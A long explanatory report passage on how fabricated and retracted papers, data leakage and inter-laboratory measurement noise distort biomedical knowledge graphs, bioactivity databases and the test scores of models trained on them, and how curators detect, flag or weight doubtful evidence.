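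Such systems can also miss retractions, because each stage may receive only a summary from the stage before. Suppose the first stage reads the fabricated paper on gene X and passes on the sentence "gene X drives the growth of stomach tumours" without a reference. A later stage that checks every cited paper for retractions will not check that paper.

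## What test scores hide about errors in the data

Researchers usually test a model on links from the same database it was trained on, so it can score well by reproducing the database's errors. A formula published in 2025 uses the test score to calculate the maximum share of recorded links that can be false, which is 10% at a score of 0.95. But the formula assumes that false links are as hard to predict as random pairs, and links from paper mills probably aren't. Another problem with drug-target data is that two laboratories measuring the same molecule often get very different values.

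### How a false link counts as a success

The usual way to test a model is to hide some of the recorded links, train it on the rest, and check how highly it ranks the hidden ones. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* reports this test on a graph of 2,620 drugs and 1,669 diseases, with 8,946 links between drugs and the diseases they treat. The researchers hid a random 10% of the links, tried 16 prediction methods, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

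The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hidden link above a randomly chosen pair with no recorded link. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method scored 0.949.

Suppose researchers run the same test on a gene-disease graph and hide the fabricated link between gene X and stomach cancer. The test rewards a model for ranking this link near the top and penalises it for ranking the link low. It also penalises a model for ranking a real but undiscovered relation highly, because nobody has recorded it yet.

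A high AUROC can hide many wrong predictions even when the data contains no false links. The drug-disease graph has about 4.36 million pairs with no recorded link, and at an AUROC of 0.949, the average hidden link ranks below about 220,000 of them. The method with the best AUROC had only 27 hidden links in its top 100 predictions. A simpler method with an AUROC of only 0.835 had 73, which would make it more useful to a company that can afford to test only a few drugs.

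### Using the score to limit the number of false links

If some of the hidden links are false, even a perfect model should miss them, which lowers its score. Suppose that a share v of the recorded links is false, and that the model ranks false links no higher or lower than random unrecorded pairs. The limit then follows in four steps:

1. A hidden link is true with probability 1 − v. The model ranks a true link above a random pair with probability A₀.
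2. A hidden link is false with probability v. The model ranks it above a random pair half the time.
3. The observed AUROC is therefore A = (1 − v) × A₀ + v/2.
4. A₀ can't exceed 1, so A can't exceed 1 − v/2, and v can't exceed 2(1 − A).

With A = 0.95, at most 2 × 0.05, or 10%, of the links can be false. If the model also makes mistakes on true links, those mistakes account for part of the missing 0.05, so fewer links can be false. With A₀ = 0.97, for example, the share of false links, v, would be 0.02/0.47, or about 4%.

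Undiscovered relations lower the score too. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* shows that if the share of recorded links that are false and the share of unrecorded pairs that are true add up to less than 1, their sum is at most 2(1 − A). This again assumes that the undiscovered relations are as easy to predict as the hidden ones.

The researchers concluded that at most 590 of their 8,946 links were wrong. Scores rose as they hid fewer links, so they extrapolated to an AUROC of 0.967 with none hidden and calculated the limit from that. The AUROC they measured, 0.949, gives a limit of about 912 wrong links.

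The true number is probably far below either limit, because the links came from databases of approved drugs and the researchers checked each one by hand. The formula can give very loose limits. For the same graph, it also allows for 288,000 undiscovered treatments, 32 times the number recorded.

### When false links are easy to predict

No study seems to have measured how predictable false links are, but many are probably easier to predict than random pairs. Suppose a paper mill uses one template to link ten microRNAs to ten cancers, producing 100 false links. If researchers hide ten of them to test a model, the model can still learn from the other 90 that these microRNAs are linked to these cancers. It will probably rank the hidden ten near the top, and the test will count them as successes. Adding this mill's papers to the database could therefore raise the model's score.

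Honest mistakes can be predictable too. Psychiatrists tested SLC6A4 for a link to depression because it fitted what they knew about serotonin, and a model trained on the same knowledge might suggest it for the same reason. Text-mining errors probably most often involve genes and diseases that papers mention a lot, and models already tend to favour nodes with many connections.

If the model ranks a false link above a random pair with probability b instead of one half, the limit on v becomes (1 − A)/(1 − b). The table shows this limit for an AUROC of 0.95.

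| Chance that a false link outranks a random pair (b) | Largest possible share of false links |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.72 | 18% |
| 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.95 or more | 100% |

The second row is a plausible case, since a method that used only the number of links at each node scored 0.721 on the drug-disease graph. In the last row, the score no longer limits how many of the links could be false. A database in which every link was false could produce an AUROC of 0.95 if the false links followed a regular enough pattern.

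Statisticians often assume that mislabelled examples look like ordinary examples of the opposite class. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a standard version, in which the recorded positives are a mixture of true positives and true negatives. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan relaxed this assumption and proved that, with enough data, a model can learn to rank examples correctly even if some are more likely to be mislabelled than others. One of their conditions is that errors are most common where the truth is least certain, as when people label difficult cases. Paper mills are more likely to follow customer demand than scientific uncertainty, so the proof probably doesn't cover errors in their papers.

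*Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* suggests looking for false links among the recorded links that the model scores unusually low, but leaves this for future work. This method might find isolated mistakes, such as a misread sentence about an obscure gene. It would probably miss the microRNA links in the example, because they support one another.

### When the answers are already in the training data

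A test is also too easy if the hidden links remain in the training data in another form, a problem called data leakage. Madeddu and colleagues found a lot of it in the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, the older graph that they cleaned to make VitaGraph. They used 70% of the relevant links for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, then looked for three kinds of overlap:

- The same link appeared in both the training and the test data, sometimes with its two ends reversed.
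- The two copies had different names for the same relation, because the source databases used different labels.
- The same drug, gene or disease appeared under two identifiers, so hiding a link from one node left it visible at the other.

Madeddu and colleagues found that 65.5% of the test links between proteins overlapped with the training data, as did 18.7% of the test links between drugs and genes, which they used as their drug-repurposing task. They found no leakage in the links between drugs and side effects, all of which came from a single source. The leakage came from merging databases that describe the same findings in different ways.

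Leakage also raises the share of links that could be false at a given AUROC. Suppose that 65.5% of false links have a copy in the training data, that the model always ranks these above random pairs, and that it treats the rest like random pairs. Then b is 0.655 + 0.345/2, or about 0.83, and an AUROC of 0.95 would allow 29% of the links to be false.

It is unclear how much the leakage inflated the scores. Madeddu and colleagues tested two models on protein links. Before they added extra information about each node, one model's AUROC fell from 0.924 on the old graph to 0.859 on the cleaned one. The other model's rose slightly, from 0.885 to 0.893. The researchers say the leakage in the old graph makes a fair comparison impossible. Scores also varied considerably between runs, and the cleaning changed the graph in other ways.

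### How far laboratories disagree

The usual test for models that predict how strongly a drug acts on a protein is different. It compares their predictions with measured values, which are themselves uncertain. Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*, searched ChEMBL for IC50 values that different laboratories had reported for the same compound and protein. They began with 616,555 values and had 10,895 left after removing copies, obvious errors and papers with authors in common.

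The standard deviation of a single value was 0.68 log units, a factor of 4.8. About 30% of the pairs differed by more than a factor of ten. Repeated measurements at Novartis, the researchers' own company, were much more consistent, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.22 for two reference drugs.

To find out why some values disagreed, the team checked pairs against the original papers, ten at each of several sizes of disagreement. At a difference of 3.2 log units, all ten pairs contained a mistake, such as a wrong unit or target. At 1.1 units, only one pair was clearly invalid and two more were doubtful. Very large disagreements therefore usually indicate a database error, while a tenfold difference often arises because two laboratories ran the experiment differently.

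The team also found a value from a retracted paper in one of the pairs that differed by only 0.02 units. Comparing results between laboratories would not have flagged it, because someone who invents data can choose a number close to one already published. Even an invented value that is off by a factor of ten wouldn't look unusual.

In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (2024), Landrum and Riniker repeated the comparison on a newer release of ChEMBL. They also examined Ki, which directly measures how tightly a compound binds and should depend less than IC50 on how a laboratory sets up its assay, or test. They then kept only assays whose recorded details, such as organism and cell type, matched.

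| Measurements compared | Differ by more than a factor of 2 | Differ by more than a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IC50, light filtering | 64% | 27% |
| IC50, matched assays | 48% | 13% |
| Ki, light filtering | 67% | 30% |
| Ki, matched assays | 69% | 32% |
| Ki, matched assays, after removing a problem group | 58% | 25% |

Matching the assays improved the IC50 data but discarded almost 99% of them. It didn't improve the Ki data at all. Landrum and Riniker traced much of the problem to 32 assays on one human enzyme, carbonic anhydrase I, from papers that shared a corresponding author. The papers reported inconsistent values for many of the same compounds and didn't give enough information to explain why. Landrum and Riniker removed these assays and others with many of the same compounds, 239 assays in all. They could confirm the problem only by reading the original papers.

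The two studies draw different conclusions from similar numbers. Kalliokoski and colleagues call the extra noise from mixing IC50 assays moderate and consider the data good enough for broad searches, in which errors partly cancel out. For any analysis that depends on a few values, they advise going back to the original papers. Landrum and Riniker object to the common practice of mixing assays to train and test models. Both views are reasonable, because a broad search can tolerate more noise than a chemist's choice between two similar molecules.

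Most values can't be compared with a measurement from another assay. Alencar Araripe, Seal and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRICHO*, collected ChEMBL's Ki data for 26 proteins and found that only 5% of the 48,184 combined data points came from more than one assay. For IC50 data on 39 proteins, the figure was 2%. They also found 3,109 pairs of identical Ki values in different documents, many of them probably copied from one paper to another. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model can predict the test value correctly by reproducing the one it memorized.

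### The ceiling on accuracy

Noise in the measurements limits how well any model can score. A model that knew every drug's true potency would still disagree with the recorded values. The usual score here is R², which for a perfect model is the share of the variation in the measurements that reflects real differences in potency:

Highest possible R² = 1 − (variance of the noise / variance of the recorded values)

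*Probabilistic Random Forest improves bioactivity predictions close to the classification threshold* (Mervin, Trapotsi and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier analysis of Ki values in ChEMBL, which estimated the noise at 0.54 log units and the highest possible R² at about 0.81. These figures are consistent if the recorded values have a standard deviation of about 1.24 log units. The noise variance is then 0.54², or 0.29, out of a total variance of 1.54, so noise accounts for 19% of the variation.

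The ceiling is lower when the molecules have similar potencies. If the recorded values had a standard deviation of only 0.8, the same noise would limit R² to 0.54. *Prediction of the potency of mammalian cyclooxygenase inhibitors with ensemble proteochemometric modeling* put the average ceiling at 0.68 for one set of drugs that act on the cyclooxygenase enzymes, the targets of common painkillers.

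A score well above the ceiling is therefore a warning that the training data may contain copies of the test values, or that the model may have learned patterns specific to the laboratory that produced both. A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the data are sound, because the ceiling's calculation treats errors as random. If a laboratory made the same mistake throughout a series of related molecules, a model could learn the mistake from some of them and reproduce it for the rest.

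Many models predict only whether a drug is active, which turns small measurement errors into wrong labels. Mervin and colleagues give the example of a compound with a measured potency of 5.1 on the log scale when the cut-off is 5. With noise of 0.3 units, the compound has only about a 63% chance of being active, but an ordinary model treats it as certainly active. With the 0.68 units that Kalliokoski and colleagues found between laboratories, the chance drops to 56%.

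Some of the noise cancels out if a model predicts the difference between two similar molecules from the same assay. *Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability* compared such differences across assays and found that, with little filtering, 12% to 15% of them disagreed by more than a factor of ten, about half the rate for single values. Predicting differences wouldn't help against fabrication if somebody had invented both values.

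### Why cleaner data may not raise the score

Cleaning the training data and checking whether the score improves may not show how much harm the errors do. In *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality*, Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker (2026) trained some models on all the ChEMBL assays for a protein and others only on assays with matching conditions. They tested the models on 422 assays held out of training. The cleaner data made no meaningful difference, and all the models ranked the compounds poorly.

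Errors may still be harmful despite this result. Matching the conditions reduced the median disagreement between assays only from 0.41 to 0.36 log units and removed about half of the data, so any benefit from less noise may have been too small to outweigh the loss. The filter also wasn't designed to find false results, so an invented measurement with complete and matching details would pass.

*AssayMatch* (2025) estimates how much each assay in the training data helps a model's predictions, then keeps the most useful ones. Models trained on the selected data could outperform a model trained on all of it. But an assay with a systematic error will also look useful if the test data contain the same error.

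### Tests split by date

In a test split by date, researchers train a model on findings published before a certain year and test how well it predicts later ones. Schiebroek and colleagues call this the gold standard in medicinal chemistry because it comes closest to how chemists use a model. A date split keeps all the results from one paper together in either the training set or the test set, whereas a random split may test a model on one result from a paper after training it on the others. A date split also tends to produce test molecules that are less like the training molecules.

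When ChEMBL data lack suitable dates, researchers can hold out one whole assay at a time from training, as Schiebroek and colleagues did. They found that this produced about the same pattern of similarity between training and test molecules as splitting the data by date. Researchers could do the same for paper mills by holding out all the papers that share a template or a group of authors. If a model's score dropped sharply, much of its success must have come from patterns within those groups.

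A date split should use each paper's publication date, because a curator may add a 2012 paper to the database in 2024. Researchers also have to remove later papers that repeat older results. Any language model in the system may still have been trained on papers published after the split date.

Training a model on older papers and testing it on newer ones can't show whether the newer findings are true. If a paper mill uses the same template from 2016 to 2024 and researchers split the data at 2020, the model learns the template from the early papers and scores well by predicting the later ones. Genuine researchers may also follow up a false claim, and if journals publish only the positive results, the model will seem to have predicted a discovery. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only later findings that several unrelated laboratories have reported.

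### New laboratory experiments

A new experiment can check a prediction without relying on the database. It needs a comparison group, because many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish at high enough doses. A laboratory could test a model's top 20 drugs alongside 20 others with similar numbers of links in the graph, without telling the staff which were which. If the model's drugs did no better, its high test score probably reflected how much researchers had written about the drugs.

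The same design could compare the predictions of a model trained with suspect papers and one trained without them. The laboratory would test the drugs that only one of the models ranked highly. A hide-and-recover test can't show which model predicts better, because the one trained on the suspect links may score higher just for predicting more of them.

Such experiments are expensive, so they are usually small. If 8 of 20 drugs worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A single failure might also be due to a mistake in the laboratory.

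An experiment can also miss the error if it tests the wrong link. In the invented example, a model recommends drug A for stomach cancer because the drug blocks the protein made by gene X. An experiment that measured whether drug A binds this protein would find that it does, because that link is true. The false link is between gene X and stomach cancer. To expose it, the laboratory would have to silence the gene in stomach cancer cells, the experiment the paper mill only pretended to do.

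## Removing suspect papers from databases and training data

To remove a retracted paper from a database, curators have to find every entry that came from it, check whether anything else supports those entries, and alert whoever has copied them. Several databases now check for retractions routinely, but few do anything about unretracted papers that look fraudulent. Software that screens for such papers makes many mistakes. If paper mills wrote 3% of cancer papers, about 60% of the flags from Scancar and colleagues' classifier could be wrong. Nobody appears to have shown that removing suspect papers improves a biomedical model's predictions.

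### From the retraction to the retrained model

Suppose a journal has just retracted the invented paper on gene X and stomach cancer, and a curator wants to remove its claim from a gene-disease database. She first has to learn of the retraction. Software can compare the database's references with retraction lists, preferably by PubMed ID as well as DOI, because some retraction records have no DOI.

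These lists used to be harder to get. The blogger at chem-bla-ics recalls that he and a colleague once wanted the Retraction Watch data but could not afford them. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, has since acquired the data and made them public. Europe PMC, the European counterpart of PubMed, has an Article Status Monitor that reports whether a journal has retracted a paper. According to *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, database curators can build this monitor into their own software. They need to recheck all their old references at every release, because journals often take years to retract a paper.

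The curator then must decide whether the reason for the retraction voids the claim in her database, because a retraction covers a whole paper, while an entry usually records one result. If the authors copied their introduction, the experiment may still be sound. If they invented the growth curves, the claim about gene X has no support, and she has little reason to trust the paper's other results. When the notice doesn't make the reason clear, it is safer to treat the claim as void, since she can restore the entry if better evidence turns up.

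A database entry based on a retracted paper can stay if independent evidence also supports it. The rule at chem-bla-ics, whose author uses retraction data to curate the pathway database WikiPathways, is that no entry should rest on a retracted article alone. A review that cites the retracted paper is not independent evidence, and neither is an entry imported from a database whose curators relied on the same paper.

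If no independent evidence supports an entry once the suspect paper is excluded, the curator can delete the entry or mark it as withdrawn. Deleting it protects people who download the whole database and never look at warnings. Marking it lets people with an old copy look up what happened to the claim. The curator could do both by moving the entry from the main files to a separate file that lists withdrawn entries and the reasons for withdrawal.

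Such a file would also help remove copies from other databases. Grissa and colleagues report that DISEASES, for example, supplies data to GeneCards, the drug-target site Pharos and an add-on for the network software Cytoscape. The maintainers of these resources could delete withdrawn entries automatically if they had kept the original identifiers.

The last step is to retrain any model that learned from the entry, because deleting a link from a knowledge graph doesn't change vectors that a model has already learned. Some databases also distribute such vectors. Szklarczyk and colleagues, for example, offer them for STRING's protein networks so that other researchers can use them in their own models. If a false interaction has shifted these vectors, STRING's team would have to recompute them from a corrected network, and everyone who had used the old ones would have to redo their work with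 the new ones.

### A record for every link

None of this works if a link has lost its paper's PubMed number, as in the invented example. Each link also needs the number of every paper that supports it. If a graph's builders merge three papers' claims into one link and keep only the first paper's number, they will delete a well-supported link when a journal retracts that paper, and they will miss a retraction of either of the others.

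To carry out every step, the builders would need to keep roughly the following for each piece of evidence behind a link:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The paper's PubMed number or DOI | Finding the link when a journal retracts the paper |
| The sentence, table or experiment | Judging whether the reason for the retraction affects this claim |
| The source database, its release and the entry's identifier | Following corrections made at the source |
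| The curator or the software version | Finding other entries with the same reading error |
| Qualifiers such as NOT | Keeping a curator's correction from turning back into the original claim |

In *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (2025), Cortes, Sundar and colleagues proposed criteria for documenting knowledge graphs and applied them to 16 graphs, including PrimeKG, Hetionet and GNBR. The criteria cover access, provenance, construction, updates, evaluation and licensing. For provenance, the team looked at whether the builders list their sources with versions or dates, whether nodes and links carry source information, and how the builders handled duplicates.

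Only one of the 16 graphs, RTX-KG2, met every criterion. Nine had clearly identified stable versions, and only seven had a public place to report problems. A researcher who finds a link based on a retracted paper may therefore have nowhere to report it and be unable to say which version contains it.

These results are probably too favorable, because Cortes and colleagues gave full credit for partial compliance and judged the graphs by their documentation without reviewing the files or code. A graph might pass the test for source information by naming only the database behind each link, which would not help anyone find a retracted paper. None of the criteria covers whether the builders check for retractions. It would be easy to add a criterion for that, and another for whether the graph names the paper behind each link.

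Cortes and colleagues also recommend wider use of the Biolink Model, which gives graphs a common vocabulary for entities and relations, and KGX, a file format for exchanging graphs. These shared standards would make it much easier to pass provenance from one graph to the next, but they can't restore a PubMed number that someone has already discarded or require anyone to act on a retraction.

### What databases do now

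DISEASES excludes some suspect papers as well as those PubMed marks as retracted. Grissa and colleagues left 826 publications out of the 2022 version because they were believed to come from several recently discovered paper mills. This is the clearest case of a database team acting without waiting for journals. But 826 is a tiny number compared with the 261,245 cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged, and the DISEASES team doesn't appear to have published a longer list since. The exclusion also applies only to text mining, so if a UniProt curator had accepted one of the 826 papers, DISEASES could still import the resulting link.

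The Guide to Pharmacology keeps retracted references and adds warning tags. *The IUPHAR/BPS Guide to PHARMACOLOGY in 2026* says that the Guide's curators regularly check their list of more than 47,000 references against the retraction tags in PubMed and Europe PMC. The two policies suit different kinds of database. People who look up a drug in the Guide see the papers behind it, so they can notice a tag. Nobody looks up each of the hundreds of papers behind a DISEASES score, so a tag would achieve little unless the software also left the paper out of the count. The Guide's tags could also get lost when its data move elsewhere, for example to PubChem, which receives regular updates from it.

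The Cambridge Structural Database, an archive of crystal structures of small molecules, takes an approach between deleting suspect entries and marking them. In 2022, a preprint described a paper mill in crystallography, and the archive's staff traced 992 structures to the papers listed there. CCDC (2025), the organisation that runs the archive, reports that it has retracted 686 of these structures after journals retracted the papers. After a review with one journal, it has no current concerns about another 39. The journals have not announced a decision on the remaining 267.

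CCDC decided to keep these 267 entries in the archive but withhold their three-dimensional coordinates. Chemists can still find each structure by name or formula, but the suspect bond lengths and angles stay out of the two reference collections that CCDC derives from the archive. In the few cases where CCDC staff have their own doubts about the data, they also withhold the two-dimensional diagram. CCDC will restore an entry if a journal clears the paper.

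A literature-mined database could do the same by keeping a suspect claim on its website but removing it from its download files. The Protein Data Bank's managers, by contrast, kept Murthy's structures in full for years while they waited for a formal decision.

The CCDC figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a human investigator's list can be. Of the 725 structures with an outcome so far, 95% ended in retraction, though the unresolved ones may turn out differently. Deleting all 992 structures at the start would have removed at least 39 that now appear sound.

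ChEMBL, STRING and Open Targets don't appear to have published a current policy on retracted papers. ChEMBL (2026) announced version 37 in May and listed data-quality work such as merging about 400 duplicate compounds and manually checking more than 3,000 chemical structures from BindingDB. The announcement doesn't mention retractions, and the team was undecided about them in its old blog post, but it may well handle them without announcing it. ChEMBL assigns every document an identifier, so users should be able to remove a retracted paper's measurements themselves fairly easily.

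STRING's text mining uses a fixed snapshot of the literature. Version 12, described in *The STRING database in 2023* (Szklarczyk, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022), used PubMed abstracts up to August 2022 and full articles up to April 2022. Even if STRING's developers had removed every paper retracted by then, later retractions could not affect the scores until they processed the literature again. DISEASES, which uses similar text-mining methods, avoids this problem by updating weekly.

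Open Targets has the most text-mined evidence to check. Its summary of the June 2026 release lists 26,191,349 pieces of evidence from genes and diseases that appear together in Europe PMC articles. Europe PMC also records retractions, so Open Targets staff could filter out retracted articles at the source, and they may already do so.

### How many flags are right

Waiting for journals leaves most unreliable papers in place, so some researchers have built software to screen for papers that journals might retract later. A flag from such software is only useful if it is likely to be right. That depends on three numbers: sensitivity, the share of bad papers that the software flags; specificity, the share of good papers that it correctly leaves alone; and prevalence, the share of all papers that are bad. The formula is:

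Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Scancar and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 0.87 in both tests and a specificity of 0.96 in one and 0.99 in the other. With the lower specificity and a prevalence of 3%, the formula gives 0.0261 / (0.0261 + 0.0388), so about 40% of flagged papers would be correctly flagged. The table shows the other combinations.

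| Share of papers from mills | Flags that are right, specificity 0.96 | Flags that are right, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 15% | 79% | 94% |

A difference of three percentage points in specificity therefore matters a great deal when mill papers are rare. The classifier flagged only about 1% of cancer papers from the early 2000s, so it can hardly have misclassified much more than 1% of the genuine ones, which supports the higher figure. But genuine papers from the 2020s may resemble mill papers more closely, especially if they cover the same microRNAs and cancers.

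Even a screen whose flags are mostly wrong can clean up a database. Suppose a database cites 10,000 cancer papers, 3% of them from mills. At the lower specificity, the classifier would flag 261 of the 300 mill papers and 388 of the 9,700 genuine ones. Deleting every flagged paper would reduce the share of mill papers from 3% to 0.4%, but it would also remove 4% of the genuine papers. Someone training a model on well-studied genes might accept that loss. For a rare disease with only three papers, deleting one could remove a true link altogether.

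Scancar and colleagues don't recommend relying on flags alone. Three journals now use their model to screen submissions, but editors decide after further checks and never reject a paper because of the flag. Authors don't learn that the model flagged their papers, so that paper mills can't adjust their templates. Database curators have less power than editors to demand original data, but they could use flags to choose which papers to check first, and those checks could include the DNA sequences.

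### Pub-Guard-LLM

Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a language model to predict whether a journal will retract a biomedical paper and to explain why. They collected 12,192 papers from PubMed, roughly a quarter of them retracted, and fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1, on 10,000 of these. They gave a larger model each paper's retraction status and had it write the explanations used to train the smaller one.

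Pub-Guard-LLM flags suspect papers using the title, the abstract and three indicators of reputation. These are the authors' h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite them; the average number of citations to papers from their institution; and the journal's rank. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of retracted papers that the model flags, was 76.2%. The best of the other models tested scored 66.9%. Without the reputation data, Pub-Guard-LLM scored 66.5%, so its advantage came mostly from that data.

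The F1 score doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity separately, but they can be roughly estimated. About 31% of the papers in an average test set were retracted. If precision and recall were both 76%, the model wrongly flagged about 11% of the unretracted papers. With a prevalence of 3%, only about 18% of its flags would be right. That is too inaccurate for automatic deletion, although some of the "wrong" flags may be bad papers that no journal has retracted yet.

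Chen and colleagues also tested the model for bias by comparing its predictions for papers with similar abstracts but different reputation data. Among 2,192 papers, they detected bias tied to a low-ranking journal in 46% of cases, to a little-cited institution in 13% and to little-cited authors in 8%. Missing data can also count against a paper. The researchers kept a label for missing data because they found that it generally went with lower quality and that including it improved the predictions. This could disadvantage a new journal that nobody has ranked yet.

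One of several remedies tested had two models argue for and against a paper and a third decide. This reduced the total number of bias cases from 1,489 to 1,035, with only a small drop in the F1 score, to 73.5%. The decrease was in cases tied to journals, while cases tied to little-cited authors and institutions rose from 448 to 546. Another method, which gave the model related papers to compare, cut the total to 276 but reduced the F1 score to 49.9%.

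Three doctors who reviewed some of the explanations had similar concerns. One objected to discrediting an author for a low h-index, writing that "everyone has to start somewhere". Another comment was that the model had mistaken a poorly written abstract for fraud. Chen and colleagues say nobody should use the system to reject manuscripts automatically, accuse anyone of misconduct or rank institutions.

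### Judging papers instead of countries

Reputation can improve a model's score even if it isn't a fair reason to remove a paper. In the general part of Chen and colleagues' collection, about a third of the retracted papers came from a leading author, a top institution or a top journal. A filter based on prestige would tend to keep these papers, and their claims may be the ones other researchers repeat most.

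A crude alternative would be to exclude papers from the countries or hospitals with the most suspect papers. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 177,907 cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Even if every flag were right, dropping all Chinese papers would discard about 320,000 papers that the classifier did not flag and keep more than 83,000 flagged papers from other countries.

The loss would also be greater for some diseases than for others. Scancar and colleagues point out that stomach and liver cancer are common in China, which may partly explain why so many papers on them were flagged. A model trained without Chinese papers would have less data on diseases that are especially common in China.

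A classifier can penalise a group of authors even without using their names. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals write in a style close to the mills' templates, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of their genuine papers. If mills wrote 15% of all the papers from these hospitals, only 43% of the flags would be right, compared with 79% or more in the table. The classifier could still have an average specificity of 0.96 across all genuine papers. Before a classifier is used to remove papers, its developers should measure its specificity separately for genuine papers from each country and field that supplies a large share of the database.

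Evidence from within a paper is a fairer basis for removing it than its authors' country or h-index, which they can do little to change. A control strand that matches a human gene, or a photograph from an unrelated article, is equally suspect whichever hospital the authors work at. If a sound paper is flagged, its authors can respond with data. These checks still favour authors in fields where papers contain nothing to check.

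### Whether removal has improved a model

No published experiment seems to have compared a biomedical model before and after removing retracted or paper-mill papers while controlling for the loss of data. Grissa and colleagues compared four versions of their text mining, but the versions used different dictionaries and collections of texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding the 826 papers. In the closest test, on the Hebrew knowledge graph, the model trained on all the links still scored highest.

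Removing whole categories of evidence can discard most of a database's links. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* describes a version of STRING's human network made without evidence from text mining or curated databases. This removed 73% of the links, reducing them from 5,969,249 to 1,620,401, but kept nearly all the proteins. The smaller network still wasn't free of published errors, because it kept laboratory results that interaction databases had taken from papers.

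Removing retracted papers would discard far less data, since they make up between 0.16% and 1.3% of the references in audited databases. Removing so few papers may barely change the average test score. Any improvement would probably show up in predictions that depended on the removed papers, such as those for rarely studied genes, so anyone testing removal should score these predictions separately.

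## Weighting evidence by the reliability of its source

A database can keep a doubtful paper but count it for less, so that its claim ranks lower unless other papers support it. To do this, somebody has to estimate how reliable each paper is. Researchers have tried to estimate this from a paper's authorship, experimental methods and type of evidence. The most useful clue so far is whether independent groups have reported the same result. Software that predicts which individual findings will hold up has had mixed success, and its largest tests were outside biomedicine.

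### Checking 51,292 claims against one set of experiments

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, took published claims from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database that a drug or other chemical raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They compared these claims with results from LINCS L1000, a US programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and measured how gene activity changed. L1000 had tested the chemical-gene pairs in 51,292 of the claims, and 45,624 of those claims had only one published finding in their favour.

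The researchers counted a claim as replicated if gene activity in L1000 changed in the direction that the paper reported. Because there are only two directions, a random claim would match about half the time. Overall, 55.6% of the claims matched, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Many effects in L1000 varied with cell type, dose or duration, and only 41% of the drug-gene pairs showed a consistent effect. Among those pairs, 60.4% of the claims matched, and the researchers used only these pairs in the rest of the analysis.

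They also scored how strongly the literature supported each claim. The score is a cautious estimate of the share of findings that would support the claim if researchers kept testing it. With n supporting findings and no opposing ones, it equals 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is 0.22 for one finding, 0.69 for seven and 0.84 for sixteen. Opposing findings lower this score, but they don't lower the scores used by DISEASES, STRING, Open Targets and INDRA. A claim with one supporting finding and ten opposing ones scored 0.03.

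The table shows how often claims with different levels of support matched L1000. The last column covers only pairs with a consistent effect.

| Support in the literature | Claims | Average supporting papers | Matches compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | 6.9 | 45.5% more |
| High | 1,083 | 3.3 | 34.5% more |
| Moderate | 3,743 | About 2 | 16.2% more |
| Low | 46,064 | About 1 | 19.0% more |
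| More findings against than for | 77 | About 1 | 28.9% fewer |

The percentages in the last column show how much more often claims matched than expected by chance, not how often they replicated. Claims with low support matched 60% of the time, which is 19% more often than chance. The best-supported claims matched 45.5% more often than chance, or about 73% of the time if chance was again close to half. A second paper made no detectable difference, since the margins of error for low and moderate support overlap.

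These figures give a rough estimate of the share of claims that are correct. Suppose that a share s of the claims is correct and always matches L1000, while the rest match half the time. The match rate is then s + (1 − s)/2, so s is the relative increase over a match rate of one half. Under this assumption, only 19% of the claims with low support are correct, compared with 45.5% of the best-supported ones.

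But L1000 contains errors too. If it showed the right direction for only 80% of the sound claims, the match rate would be 0.5 + 0.3s, and the two shares would rise to about 32% and 76%. A paper may also correctly report an effect in a tissue that behaves differently from the cells in L1000. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge errors in the experiments but argue that they don't depend on what scientists expected to find or whom they worked with. The comparison between well-supported and poorly supported claims is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how many claims are true.

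Pfeiffer and Hoffmann had also found that claims about yeast proteins were more likely to hold up if they had been repeated. Danchev's team went further and examined who had done the repeating.

### When the same authors confirm their own claim

Two papers about the same drug and gene agreed on the direction of the effect in 98.9% of cases if they shared an author, and in 88.9% if they didn't. To test whether shared authors make agreement less reliable, the researchers took 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the L1000 gene-expression data.

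The team measured the overlap between two papers as the number of shared authors divided by the total number of distinct authors across the two papers. If two papers have five authors each and share two, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. A claim's independence score is 1 minus the average overlap between all pairs of its papers. The team calculated similar scores for the methods the papers used and the earlier work they cited.

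Moving from the lowest independence score in the data to the highest multiplied the odds of replication by 6.3 for authors, 6.3 for methods and 5.5 for citations. These effects overlap, because people who work together tend to use the same methods and cite the same papers. When the researchers put all their measures into one model, the amount of support in the literature and how far a few people dominated the authorship explained most of the differences.

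For claims with many supporting papers, the predicted chance of replication was about 45% higher if the work was spread evenly among many authors than if a few people dominated it. A widely supported claim that came only from a field dominated by a few people was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. A database could reasonably count ten papers from such a field as little more than one.

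Checking for shared authors would be a poor way to catch paper mills, however. A mill's customers may work at different hospitals and never have met, so its papers can look independent even if one person wrote them all. Overlap in methods and citations might reveal them, since papers written from the same template probably share both. Danchev's team did not test this.

### Turning the clues into a probability

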